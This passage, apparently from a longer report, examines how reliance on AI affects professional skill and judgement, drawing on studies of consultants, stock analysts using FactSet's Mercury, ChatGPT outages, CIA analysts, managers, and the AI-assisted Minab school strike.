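Most people who use AI for work they lack the skill to do don't want to learn the skill. A consultant who needs one chart from an awkward data file gains little from a month of Python lessons. Relying on AI makes the most sense when the answer already exists and the hard part is finding it. An essay on borrowed expertise from Brookings, a think tank, argues that this describes much of customer service and consulting, as well as routine legal, medical and accounting work. That may be true, but the Finnish accountants' work was also routine, and they had to relearn it when they no longer had their software.

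It is unclear how much the type of task matters. SUFE's *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* describes an experiment in which AI helped technical and marketing specialists plan web articles as well as web analysts did, but helped novices less with carrying out the work. In the BCG trial, however, the largest gain was in coding, which involves carrying out work rather than planning it.

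It matters more whether the borrower can tell a good result from a bad one. Sometimes this takes no special skill, since anyone can see whether a timer prints a number every second. The consultant advising the chain of shoe shops could ask an AI system to combine the nine shops' sales with a list of loyalty-card holders, and then forecast how many customers would move to another branch if one shop closed. If some customers appear on the list twice, the combined file may count their purchases twice. A consultant who can't program can catch this by comparing total sales with the company's accounts.

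Suppose instead that the system builds its forecast from past closures and then tests it on the same ones. The forecast will look more accurate than it is, and the sales will still add up. To spot the problem, the consultant has to know that a fair test needs data that wasn't used to build the forecast, which is part of the skill the consultant relied on the system to supply. A current AI model would probably avoid such an elementary mistake, but the mistakes it does make are likely to be harder for a beginner to notice.

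AI can also help with checking. The statistics task in the BCG trial partly tested whether people could find faults in an AI system's advice, and consultants with ChatGPT scored 20 points higher on it than those without. Their own knowledge still seemed to matter, since consultants with ChatGPT who could already code came within 5 points of the data scientists, compared with 12 points for all consultants with ChatGPT.

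Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams include someone who understands data science deeply to evaluate what less technical colleagues produce with AI. This is a good arrangement if the firm can find such a person. Neely (2026), in *The skill was in the tool, not the person*, points out that managers often take AI-assisted work as evidence that a junior analyst is developing quickly, and proposes that firms test what people can do without the tool before promoting them. The test should resemble the checking that the new job involves. For example, an analyst who will review other people's forecasts should be able to find the fault in a forecast that was tested on the same data used to build it, but doesn't need to write Python from memory.

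## Stock analysts with AI built into their data service

Unlike consultants, who often never learn whether their advice was right, stock analysts can compare their earnings forecasts with the figures companies later publish. Researchers can use the same figures to check whether the forecasts got better or worse once AI took over part of the work.

### From company accounts to a forecast

A stock analyst at a brokerage, a firm that trades shares for investors, follows a set of companies and advises clients about them. The analyst reads each company's accounts, listens to its managers discuss results on calls, and looks up figures in a data service such as Bloomberg or FactSet. The analyst then models the company's sales and costs to forecast earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares, estimates what the shares are worth, and publishes a report that recommends buying,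 holding or selling them. Grennan writes in *AI and High-Skilled Work* that clients value accurate forecasts, but also access to a company's managers and information that isn't in the accounts.

Analysts have mostly used AI for the early steps of their work. Christ, Kim and Yip surveyed 190 analysts for *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry* (2025) and found that 58 per cent used AI at least a little. Fifty-six used it to summarise text and 37 to collect data, but only 11 used it to develop a forecasting model and six to produce stock recommendations. More than half worried that its output was inaccurate or biased. Yet in an experiment the paper describes, GPT-4 used companies' financial statements to predict changes in earnings and was right in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 53 per cent for the analysts' consensus.

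Use has probably grown since. *Survey finds AI core to Wall Street research workflows* (Knowles, 2026) reports that 93 per cent of 529 finance professionals surveyed were using or evaluating AI. But the survey came from Hebbia, which sells AI to finance firms, and only a quarter of respondents said their firm or team had fully integrated it. Some brokerages have their own systems. Morgan Stanley (2024) launched one that searches and summarises the more than 70,000 research reports the bank publishes each year.

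### Longer reports with more in them

In December 2023 FactSet launched Mercury, an AI tool that answers plain-language questions from FactSet's databases, draws charts and assembles presentations. Subscribers paid nothing extra for it. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) uses the launch to study how AI changes analysts' work. The researchers collected reports on American companies from January 2022 to October 2024 and matched them to a database of earnings forecasts. One report can cover several companies, so they counted each pairing of a report and a company separately, for a total of 46,853. The reports came from 413 teams at 21 brokerages, though JPMorgan and Wells Fargo alone published about 60 per cent of them.

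The researchers compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. If *F* is the average for reports citing FactSet and *O* the average for the others, the estimated effect is (*F* after − *F* before) − (*O* after − *O* before). Anything that changed both groups equally, such as an eventful year for the economy, cancels out. The researchers also adjusted for the analyst, the date, and yearly changes at each company and brokerage.

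They had a language model read the reports and count the distinct sources, topics and methods of analysis in each. After the launch, these counts rose by 26, 24 and 21 per cent respectively in reports citing FactSet, relative to the other reports. Sources for charts rose by 29 per cent, which makes sense for a tool that draws charts. The September 2026 version of Xue and colleagues' paper replaces the larger figures in the December 2025 version, which many people still quote. The earlier version gave increases of 40, 34 and 25 per cent, and a 59 per cent rise in forecast errors.

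Part of the gain in sources came from longer reports. Reports citing FactSet gained about 2.3 sources in their text, but only 0.9 when the researchers compared reports of similar length. Xue and colleagues reasonably reply that a tool that finds more material will make reports longer. Still, an analyst can cite more sources and miss the most important one.

### Less accurate forecasts

Analysts also worked faster with FactSet after the launch. Their reports were about 3 percentage points more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate compared with those of other analysts.

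To measure accuracy, the researchers took the median error of all analysts who had recently covered the company, subtracted the analyst's own error, and divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors varied. If the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 5 cents, an analyst who misses by 8 cents scores (10 − 8) / 5, or 0.4. After the launch, the score for reports citing FactSet fell by 0.157 relative to other reports. A drop of that size would increase the analyst's error in this example from 8 cents to about 8.8 cents.

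The fall was concentrated among analysts who had a lot to do. The researchers divided them in three ways.

| Heavier or lighter workload | Change in accuracy, heavier | Change in accuracy, lighter | Probability of such a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few companies to follow | −0.174 | +0.044 | 2.9% |
| Small or large team | −0.191 | −0.020 | 6.9% |
| Forecasts revised for several companies that day, or for one | −0.205 | −0.066 | 9.2% |

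Xue and colleagues infer that attention had become the scarce resource. Mercury made information easy to find, but analysts still had to check it, decide which parts mattered and turn them into a single forecast. An analyst following 30 companies may not have had time to do that with the extra material.

The pattern is consistent, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the first two columns. The probabilities in the last column cover only gaps in the direction the researchers expected. The usual test covers gaps in both directions, which would roughly double the probabilities and put all three above the conventional 5 per cent limit.

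The researchers also found that reports citing FactSet contained more conflicting signals about earnings after the launch, and that forecasts were less accurate in reports with more conflict. The increase in conflict could explain less than 3 per cent of the 0.157 fall in accuracy. Their measure of conflict rose by 0.016, and each full point was associated with 0.256 less accuracy, which gives a loss of about 0.004.

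### A computer with the same inputs

Xue and colleagues tested whether Mercury had simply filled the reports with poor information. They trained a random forest, a machine-learning program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to forecast the same earnings. Its 66 inputs included the positive and negative signals in each report, the company's past results and other analysts' recent forecasts. The researchers trained it on 70 per cent of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits.

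The program was slightly more accurate than the analysts overall. In these tests, the analysts' accuracy fell by 0.100 after the launch, while the program's rose by 0.018, which could easily be chance. The program also did no worse on the reports of busy analysts. If Mercury had supplied mostly useless information, the program's accuracy should have fallen too, so the result suggests that the problem was how people used the information.

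But the program's inputs included past earnings and the consensus of other analysts, so it could have kept forecasting well even if the signals in the reports had got worse. It also worked from the finished reports, so it never had to process the material the analyst had read and left out. A separate test found no sign that the reports' signals had become less informative about later earnings, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate decline.

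Analysts also differ from a random forest in ways other than attention. An analyst who showed automation bias by trusting a wrong summary from Mercury would also have lost accuracy when the random forest didn't. Xue and colleagues tested whether analysts had rushed reports out without reviewing them, and found that accuracy fell no more in reports published within three days of an earnings announcement than in later ones. But an analyst can publish late and still not have checked the figures.

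### Who actually used the tool

Xue and colleagues could see only whether a report cited FactSet, as many had for years, and not whether anyone used Mercury. They therefore count an analyst who looked up one figure in FactSet by hand as exposed to AI, but not one who spent all day with ChatGPT and cited Bloomberg.

The researchers looked for indirect signs of use. A junior analyst told them about using FactSet's AI every day, and two of their three measures suggested that reports citing FactSet read more like AI-written text after the launch. Neither result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and the third measure showed no such change. However, analysts could have used Mercury to find data without using it to write. FactSet's preview programme for AI products had just over 50 clients at the end of its 2024 financial year, shortly before the study period ended. If most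 analysts needed to be in that programme to use Mercury, many of the reports in the study were prepared without it.

Xue and colleagues argue that such mix-ups make their estimates conservative, because they blur the difference between the two groups. That is true if other AI tools have the same effects as Mercury. But the accuracy score compares analysts with their rivals. If the rivals were forecasting better with ChatGPT or their own bank's AI, analysts who used FactSet would score lower even if their own forecasts were no worse, and the study would exaggerate the harm.

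The mix of analysts citing FactSet also changed after the launch. The share of reports citing it rose from about a quarter to nearly half, with the largest increases at smaller brokerages and in larger teams. When the researchers compared each analyst's forecasts for the same company over time, the fall in accuracy shrank to 0.097, which could be due to chance. Reports citing FactSet's competitors showed no similar fall, so a problem common to all data services is an unlikely explanation.

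*The Influence of Financial Data Subscriptions on Analyst Research* (Coleman, Dyer and Lang, 2025), which also used the sources that reports cite, found that analysts became more accurate when their brokerage subscribed to more data services. Busy and inexperienced analysts benefited most, so extra information doesn't always overwhelm people who are short of time. Perhaps it helps when analysts are looking for a particular figure and gets in the way when a tool gives them a lot of material it has selected, though nobody has tested that explanation.

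### Brokerages where AI goes with better forecasts

Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found in *AI-powered Analysts* that analysts issued more accurate earnings forecasts at brokerages that had integrated AI more fully. The benefit was larger for analysts with less experience of the company. AI also seemed to reduce decision fatigue, which makes analysts' forecasts worse the more they work in a day. Xue and colleagues found almost the reverse, with the largest loss on days when analysts revised forecasts for several companies.

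Both results can be true because the two groups of researchers studied different kinds of help. A tool that reads filings and fills in spreadsheets reduces the analyst's work. Mercury can do this too, but it also makes it easy to add another chart or comparison, which the analyst then has to think about. Similarly, if the consultant advising the chain of shoe shops asks a chatbot to pull the rents from nine leases, the consultant has more time to interview the shop's manager. Asking it for everything relevant to the future of the high street instead produces another forty pages to read.

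Analysts at banks that invest in AI seem to spend the time they save on further research. In *Beyond Automation*, Shanthikumar and Yoo found that these analysts took part in more earnings calls, covered new companies and industries, and made better and bolder forecasts, especially where private information mattered most. The analysts handed much of the processing of public documents to AI and put more effort into finding information those documents didn't contain.

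A brokerage that invests heavily in AI may also hire specialists who know how to use it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 3 to 5 per cent more a year, after adjusting for risk, than those that didn't, and attributes part of the difference to the funds' AI talent. Other investment companies had no significant gain. The FactSet study, by contrast, covers only about the first ten months after a new tool was added to a service analysts already had.

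The amount of use could also matter. *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, a preprint, reports that moderate use of AI improved analysts' accuracy, but heavy reliance weakened the gain. All of this evidence is observational. Brokerages that can afford AI can probably also afford better analysts, so the accuracy attributed to AI may be due to the analysts' skill.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in spring 2023, was closer to an experiment. Christ and colleagues recount that analysts who had used ChatGPT before the ban forecast less accurately during it. Xue and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by pointing out that ChatGPT mainly saved analysts routine work, so losing it left them with less attention to spare. If so, analysts were already short of attention before Mercury arrived, and whether an AI tool helps them depends on how much attention it frees and how much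 it uses up.

### Executives forecast Nvidia's share price

Kimbrough and colleagues also found that AI reduced analysts' optimism. An experiment with people who don't forecast for a living found the opposite. For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the chipmaker Nvidia's share price. The participants then consulted either ChatGPT or their peers and forecast again.

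People who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, while people who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT relied on past trends, that people deferred to it as an authority, and that it lacked the fear of loss a peer might express.

The first explanation has some support. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models forecast that recent trends in a share's returns will continue, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their ranges were too narrow. Someone who asked such a model about a share that had risen a lot would probably then expect it to rise further.

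The effect on confidence is more informative than the effect on accuracy. Everyone forecast the same share, so which group was right depended on a single price. If Nvidia had risen sharply instead, the experiment would have seemed to show that ChatGPT improves forecasts, because its users were more optimistic. A proper test of accuracy would need many companies, including some that rise and some that fall.

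In a broader comparison, Cao's *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* found that an AI trained on company disclosures and industry and economic data predicted share returns better than most analysts. Analysts still did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value lay in assets such as patents and brands. Combining the analysts' forecasts with the AI's improved on the AI alone and greatly reduced extreme errors. The executives had also started from their own forecasts, but they moved them towards ChatGPT's outlook. Averaging each executive's forecast with ChatGPT's by formula would at least have limited how far it could move.

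### When ChatGPT stops working

Investors outside brokerages also rely on AI. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that people traded fewer American shares while ChatGPT was down. They studied eight outages between February and August 2023, which averaged about two hours each (Chong, *Generative AI and the stock market*). Trading volume fell by roughly 10 per cent of its usual level, and by more for companies that had just released news. The drop came about 30 minutes after an outage began, which suggests that investors used ChatGPT to make sense of information before trading rather than to place trades.

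*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading during 21 ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Trading by small private investors fell by 5.6 per cent during the outages. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) adds that these investors' trades began to follow the mood AI detected in company news soon after ChatGPT's release, but stopped doing so during outages.

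He also found signs that investors disagreed more when ChatGPT was unavailable, though he inferred this from trading patterns and had no access to anyone's questions or trading accounts. When ChatGPT works, many investors may be getting much the same answer to the same question. Each might reason a little better with it while all of them make the same mistake, and a test of individual skill would not detect that risk.

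The fall in trading is evidence that some investors depended on ChatGPT, since they traded less when it was unavailable. It does not show that anyone had lost a skill. Investors who expected ChatGPT back within two hours may have waited, and many small investors never knew how to analyse a set of accounts. Trading less may even have saved some of them money.

The timing makes deskilling even less likely. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so investors had used it for at most nine months by the last of the eight outages. The Italian analysts had used it for about four months before the ban. The analysts forecast less accurately without it, which is a better sign of dependence than a fall in trading, but they had also lost a tool they had organised their work around.

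A brokerage could find out more by testing its analysts before, during and after a period with AI, as Pedersen and colleagues did with endoscopists in Norway, and comparing them with analysts who worked without AI throughout. It could score the analysts' earnings forecasts against the companies' published earnings.

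## Intelligence analysts and managers, whose judgements are hard to score

A stock analyst who follows 30 American companies can check about 120 quarterly forecasts a year against published earnings. An intelligence analyst who judges that a foreign government will probably not test a missile this year gets far less feedback, as does a manager who decides to close a shop.

Analysts' judgements are hard to score partly because there are few results to go on. Suppose an analyst describes certain events as 80 per cent likely, and a supervisor suspects that such events happen only 70 per cent of the time. The supervisor would need about 140 forecasts with known outcomes for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. An analyst who makes ten such judgements a year would take 14 years to make that many.

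Some judgements can never be checked against a result. If a warning leads a government to reinforce an embassy and nobody attacks it, the warning may have been wrong or it may have worked. The owner of the shoe shops who closes a branch never learns what it would have earned the following year. This makes it very hard to show whether AI has improved or weakened these people's judgement, and people on either side rely mostly on argument.

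### AI co-workers at the CIA

CIA analysts turn reports from spies, intercepted messages and public sources into assessments for the president and other officials. In a speech on 9 April 2026, the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years all of its analytic platforms would include AI "co-workers". Two news stories on the speech, Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) and *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), list what these co-workers would do.

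| Task for the AI co-worker | Part of deliberation |
|---|---|
| Sort incoming material and flag trends | Gathering and analysing evidence |
| Help draft key judgements | Weighing options, here rival explanations or forecasts |
| Test conclusions | Checking the result |
| Compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis | Checking the result |
| Edit for clarity | None |

Ellis called these basic tasks and said that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking. That is true of editing, but key judgements are the main conclusions of an assessment, so it matters whether the analyst has reached a conclusion before the AI drafts them. If so, the analyst loses little by letting the AI word it. An analyst who starts from the AI's draft has to decide whether to disagree with it, and many of the BCG consultants who started that way never did.

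The CIA ran more than 300 AI projects in 2025, and Ellis said it had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade, with humans still making the key decisions. No public test has measured how well CIA analysts perform with these tools, or how well they perform without them after a period of use.

### Who supplies the explanations

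Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the US National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's in-house journal in June 2026 that the main danger of generative AI comes early in an analyst's work. Older technology gave analysts more data and faster processing, but people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can frame the problem and suggest hypotheses, so it can influence an analyst before there is a conclusion to check.

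An invented case shows how this could go wrong. An analyst asks a chatbot why a president has moved troops towards a border. It offers three explanations: an exercise, pressure on the neighbour during trade talks, or preparation for an invasion. The analyst then learns that the president sent only regiments whose officers he distrusts. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each explanation *H*ᵢ after this evidence *E*:

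P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) P(*H*ᵢ) / Σⱼ P(*E* | *H*ⱼ) P(*H*ⱼ)

The sum at the bottom covers only the explanations the analyst has thought of. The table shows what happens if the analyst misses a fourth explanation, that the president fears a coup and wants those regiments far from the capital.

| Explanation | Chance of the evidence if it is true | Three explanations: before → after | Four explanations: before → after |
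|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 10% | 50% → 56% | 45% → 28% |
| Pressure in talks | 10% | 30% → 33% | 27% → 17% |
| Invasion | 5% | 20% → 11% | 18% → 6% |
| Fear of a coup | 80% | Not considered | 10% → 50% |

An analyst who considers only the chatbot's three explanations handles the evidence correctly but becomes more confident that the exercise is the right one. If the analyst also considers a coup, it becomes the most likely explanation. Checking the three suggestions against the evidence, however carefully, doesn't produce a fourth. A good analyst might notice that the evidence was unlikely under all three and look for another, but that takes someone who is used to coming up with explanations.

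Human colleagues also leave things out when they frame problems for one another, but different colleagues tend to leave out different things, while a whole agency may use the same model. Pfaff worries that AI will push analysts towards the most common interpretation, although their profession is supposed to value dissent. Pfaff also expects busy analysts to accept fluent text uncritically, and juniors to have fewer of the exchanges with mentors that teach them to judge evidence.

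Pfaff also claims that AI cannot think, partly on the grounds that chatbots say they can't produce new knowledge. A chatbot's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do, and the argument about framing doesn't depend on whether AI can think. An AI that reasoned very well would probably influence how analysts see a problem even more, because they would have more reason to trust it.

Pfaff proposes that analysts state what AI contributed and which prompts they used. Pfaff also proposes that agencies require devil's advocacy and other methods that force people to consider alternatives, use several AI models alongside human judgement, train analysts in AI's weaknesses, and keep records so that they can investigate mistakes later.

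Keeping the prompts is probably the most useful of these, since a reviewer could see whether the analyst had any hypotheses before asking AI for some. Labelling AI's contribution is hard because an analyst can mark a paragraph that a machine wrote but may not remember where an idea came from. Several models can also miss the same explanation. Investigating mistakes depends on discovering them, which in this work can take years.

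An agency could test the central claim sooner by giving analysts fictional cases with a planted clue, as BCG did, and randomly assigning half the analysts to list their own explanations before using the AI. Old cases would be less suitable, because the model's training data may include their outcomes.

### The case for automating more

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, takes nearly the opposite view of what holds intelligence back. It argues that machines already find correlations in seconds, but analysts then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to validate the sources and managers to approve the report. Meanwhile, officials make decisions faster than the daily briefing can inform them. The article therefore recommends that agencies redesign the whole process around AI instead of adding tools to single steps.

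The argument is most convincing where there is too much material for people to read. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, has a program that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, so that its analysts can concentrate on the relevant messages among millions. Without the program, nobody would read most of those messages, so handing over this work takes little practice away from anyone. Analysts still need to know what the program tends to discard.

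The article's example of an ambassador with 30 minutes before a meeting is less convincing. The ambassador asks an AI system for a current picture of the threats, tests an assumption and receives a validated assessment. An analyst in the room might have told the ambassador to worry about a different assumption. The article accepts that expert judgement and validation will become more valuable as information moves faster, and that nobody has settled how to validate AI-assisted analysis or how much confidence to place in it. Those questions should be answered before the redesign, because the slow steps it would speed up include the ones where people check the work.

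The article also describes the pace of the American air campaign against Iran as unprecedented. AI helped US forces strike roughly 13,000 targets in just over a month, and one of the first strikes hit a school.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. US officials have told reporters that the missiles were American, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

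US forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Maven thus took over part of the analysis and some of the weighing of options.

Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg. American databases listed the school site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Walls appear to have separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected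 to the main targeting database. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

Press reports agree that the intelligence was out of date, but they differ on how people treated the software. Officials told Bloomberg that some users expected Maven to flag stale records, though it isn't clear why. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays almost the opposite account from CNN's sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

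In the first account, people skipped a check because they believed a machine was doing it. In the second, they overrode a machine that was right. Both accounts could be true, but of different people or different software. Training staff to distrust the software would help only with the first problem, and could make the second worse.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blamed humans for supplying Maven with stale data. These accounts do not rule out over-reliance, because software can work as intended while its users expect too much of it.

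Other things had changed as well. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and hitting more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time to confirm each one. Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the launch. A slower team without Maven might have worked from the same database entry and chosen the same building. American forces made deadly mistakes before they had AI. In 1988, the warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

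Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, KEYT reports, but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. American forces had that duty whether or not a machine had recommended the strike.

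Minab may be an example of people trusting a machine too much, but it is not evidence that analysts have lost a skill, because nobody has tested how well Maven's users can spot a doubtful target without it.

The military may not be able to find out how often such errors happen. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes (Airwars, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*, 2026). Without that record, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without AI. A clinic that logs whether its polyp detector was on has better information. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) found that civilian harm in Somalia increased when the United States introduced AI to its targeting there, but the increase may have had other causes.

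Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, and that this matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies the existing process can make the same error faster.

### Managers and practical wisdom

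Managers rarely face decisions like these, but they too must often act before they know whether they are right. In the *Academy of Management Review*, Dirk Lindebaum, Natarajan Balasubramanian and two colleagues describe a model of how AI may affect managers. The four use Aristotle's word *phronesis* for the practical wisdom that managers build through experience, reflection and dealing with other people. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises the argument.

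The model has two paths. On the first, a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. The manager stops asking questions, seeking other people's views and learning from what happens, and so comes to depend on answers that don't take the particular workplace into account. Lindebaum and colleagues call the gradual loss of knowledge-related abilities "epistemic de-skilling". A new manager who never had these abilities would fail to acquire them.

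The shoe chain's area manager, for example, might have a shop where sales have dropped and two assistants have resigned. A chatbot can produce a sensible staff retention plan in a few seconds. If the manager drives to the shop instead, one of the remaining assistants may mention that the new supervisor changes the rota every Thursday night. The visit solves this problem and teaches the manager to ask about rotas next time. A manager who uses the chatbot misses that lesson, even if the plan works.

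On the second path, which the researchers call "epistemic up-skilling", the manager uses AI to challenge assumptions, explore alternatives and test a decision. AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who has to justify the decision must supply the missing explanation. Lindebaum and colleagues therefore think this path is most likely when managers know that someone will hold them accountable.

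This theory is untested. Nobody has followed managers along either path or measured their judgement with and without AI. Lindebaum also has a declared position on the subject, as the advocate and owner of "AI-free scholarship", a registered trademark mentioned in *On the Dangers of Large-Language Model Mediated Learning for Human Capital*. The model may still be right, but this position is a reason to want evidence from other people.

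Evidence from other jobs only partly supports the claim about time pressure. The busiest stock analysts seemed to lose the most accuracy after FactSet launched its AI tool, which fits the claim. But the BCG consultants who accepted GPT-4's wrong answer used only about half of the hour they had, so people evidently take the shortcut even when they have plenty of time.

The claim about accountability has a similar problem. The Finnish accountants were legally responsible for their tax reports but still didn't check them, perhaps because for years nobody had asked them to explain a figure.

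Having to defend a decision aloud might work better. An area manager who has to tell the chain's owner why a supervisor should go can expect to be asked, "Did you talk to her?" A written justification is a much weaker safeguard, because the chatbot can write that too. The model depends on gaps in AI's explanations being noticeable, but GPT-4 gave the consultants many fluent reasons for the wrong brand. Newer systems may leave even fewer visible gaps for a manager to fill.

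Researchers could test this by randomly varying how much time managers get and whether they have to defend their decisions in person. After several months, all the managers would work through new cases without AI. The cases could include planted facts that change the right course of action, so the researchers wouldn't have to rely entirely on opinions about who had shown wisdom.

### Skills that move

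Pfaff and Lindebaum both expect people who stop doing part of the work to become worse at judging it, but calculators and spreadsheets give reason to doubt this. The meta-analyses of classroom studies found that pupils who used calculators became better at solving problems. Before spreadsheets, a manager who wanted to see next year's budget with lower sales had to wait while somebody recalculated every line. With a spreadsheet, the same manager could try twenty versions in an afternoon. People got more practice at asking what would happen if an assumption were wrong, though they did less arithmetic.

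On this view, people's skill shifts to the work that machines don't do. Cristofaro, Moccia and Black (2026) apply this to business schools in *Rethinking management education in the age of artificial intelligence*, and want them to shift from teaching analysis to developing judgement. A bolder version holds that a skill may not be worth keeping if machines perform it better, because practice takes time and clients get worse work while somebody practises on their case. Few patients, for example, would want open abdominal surgery just so that a surgeon could practise it, when keyhole surgery would do.

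People who used calculators and spreadsheets, however, still chose the problem, the figures and the purpose. Whether the comparison holds for AI depends on what people delegate to it.

### Factual estimates

The reply is strongest for estimates of fact, such as the size of a country's wheat harvest or the number of customers who will follow a closed shop to another branch. Each has a right answer, and the person who needs it doesn't care where it came from. If a machine's estimates are reliably closer, an analyst who insists on using their own does the job worse.

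AI also makes the scoring easier. An analyst may need 14 years to build a record, but a model can answer a thousand questions whose outcomes are already known in a day. An agency could grade each answer with the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. The questions must concern events after the model's training data ends, because otherwise that data may include the answers.

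An AI that scores well on a thousand ordinary questions may still misjudge whether a particular ruler will start a war. Such events are rare, and the ruler may be trying to deceive whoever is watching. Analysts should keep practising such estimates, at least until someone can score the AI on them, but they have much less reason to keep forecasting wheat harvests themselves.

### Checking the machine

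People who hand over a task usually keep the job of checking it, but only some kinds of check require skill at the task itself. In Minab, someone with a recent satellite image could have seen the playground without knowing how to compile a target list. Torpey also describes a chatbot that wrongly told a special operations analyst that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The analyst didn't need to be better than the chatbot at writing reports to ask which source had reported the cargo.

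Other checks depend on having done the work. Someone using a calculator can catch a misplaced decimal point only if they have a rough idea of the answer. The Finnish accountants had spreadsheets for the arithmetic, but did not know that a step was missing. An analyst who has never had to explain a troop movement will find it hard to notice that a list of possible explanations leaves out a coup. People still need the old skill for these checks, but they no longer get any practice at it.

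Software can do some of the checking. After the Minab strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. This is clearly better than relying on tired staff to notice, but somebody has to decide what the software should look for. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries don't get features to prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

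### Choices about what to value

Deciding what to look for is partly deciding what matters, and the comparison with calculators fails for such decisions because no later event can show whether a machine got them right. People can compare a machine's harvest estimates and their own with the actual harvest, but they have no such check on its judgement of how much twelve jobs should matter to the owner of a shoe chain.

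One decision can involve both kinds of question. Let *p* be the probability that a building is a military target, *B* the benefit of destroying it if it is, and *C* the harm of destroying it if it is a school. On a bare cost-benefit view, a commander should attack only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* must exceed *C* / (*B* + *C*). If the harm is nine times the benefit, *p* must be above 90 per cent, and if it is 99 times the benefit, above 99 per cent. Better intelligence improves the estimate of *p* but does not determine how bad it is to kill children. The law also limits this calculation, since an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and can't simply accept a convenient probability.

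A machine might still predict what a person would choose. Software with a record of 200 decisions the shoe chain's owner has made about opening hours could probably make the next one, and the owner would lose little by letting it. Closing a branch is different because the owner may not have a settled preference to predict. An owner who visits the shop, meets the staff and has to tell them the news may discover that the jobs matter more, or less, than they had thought. AI can help by pointing out something the owner has missed, such as what the closure would do to the café next door. The owner still has to decide how much that counts and must answer to the staff.

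People can also hand over such a choice without meaning to, by adopting whatever goal the machine serves. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems mainly serve to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, the head of Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, but the war was still going on in late November.

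## Students and players who practise with a stronger machine

Researchers have used schools and board games to find out what people learn when they practise with a machine that is better than they are, because answers in these settings can be checked quickly. A teacher can mark a student's algebra the same day, and a chess program can grade a move in seconds, while intelligence analysts may wait years to learn whether they were right.

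### A chatbot and a tutor in the classroom

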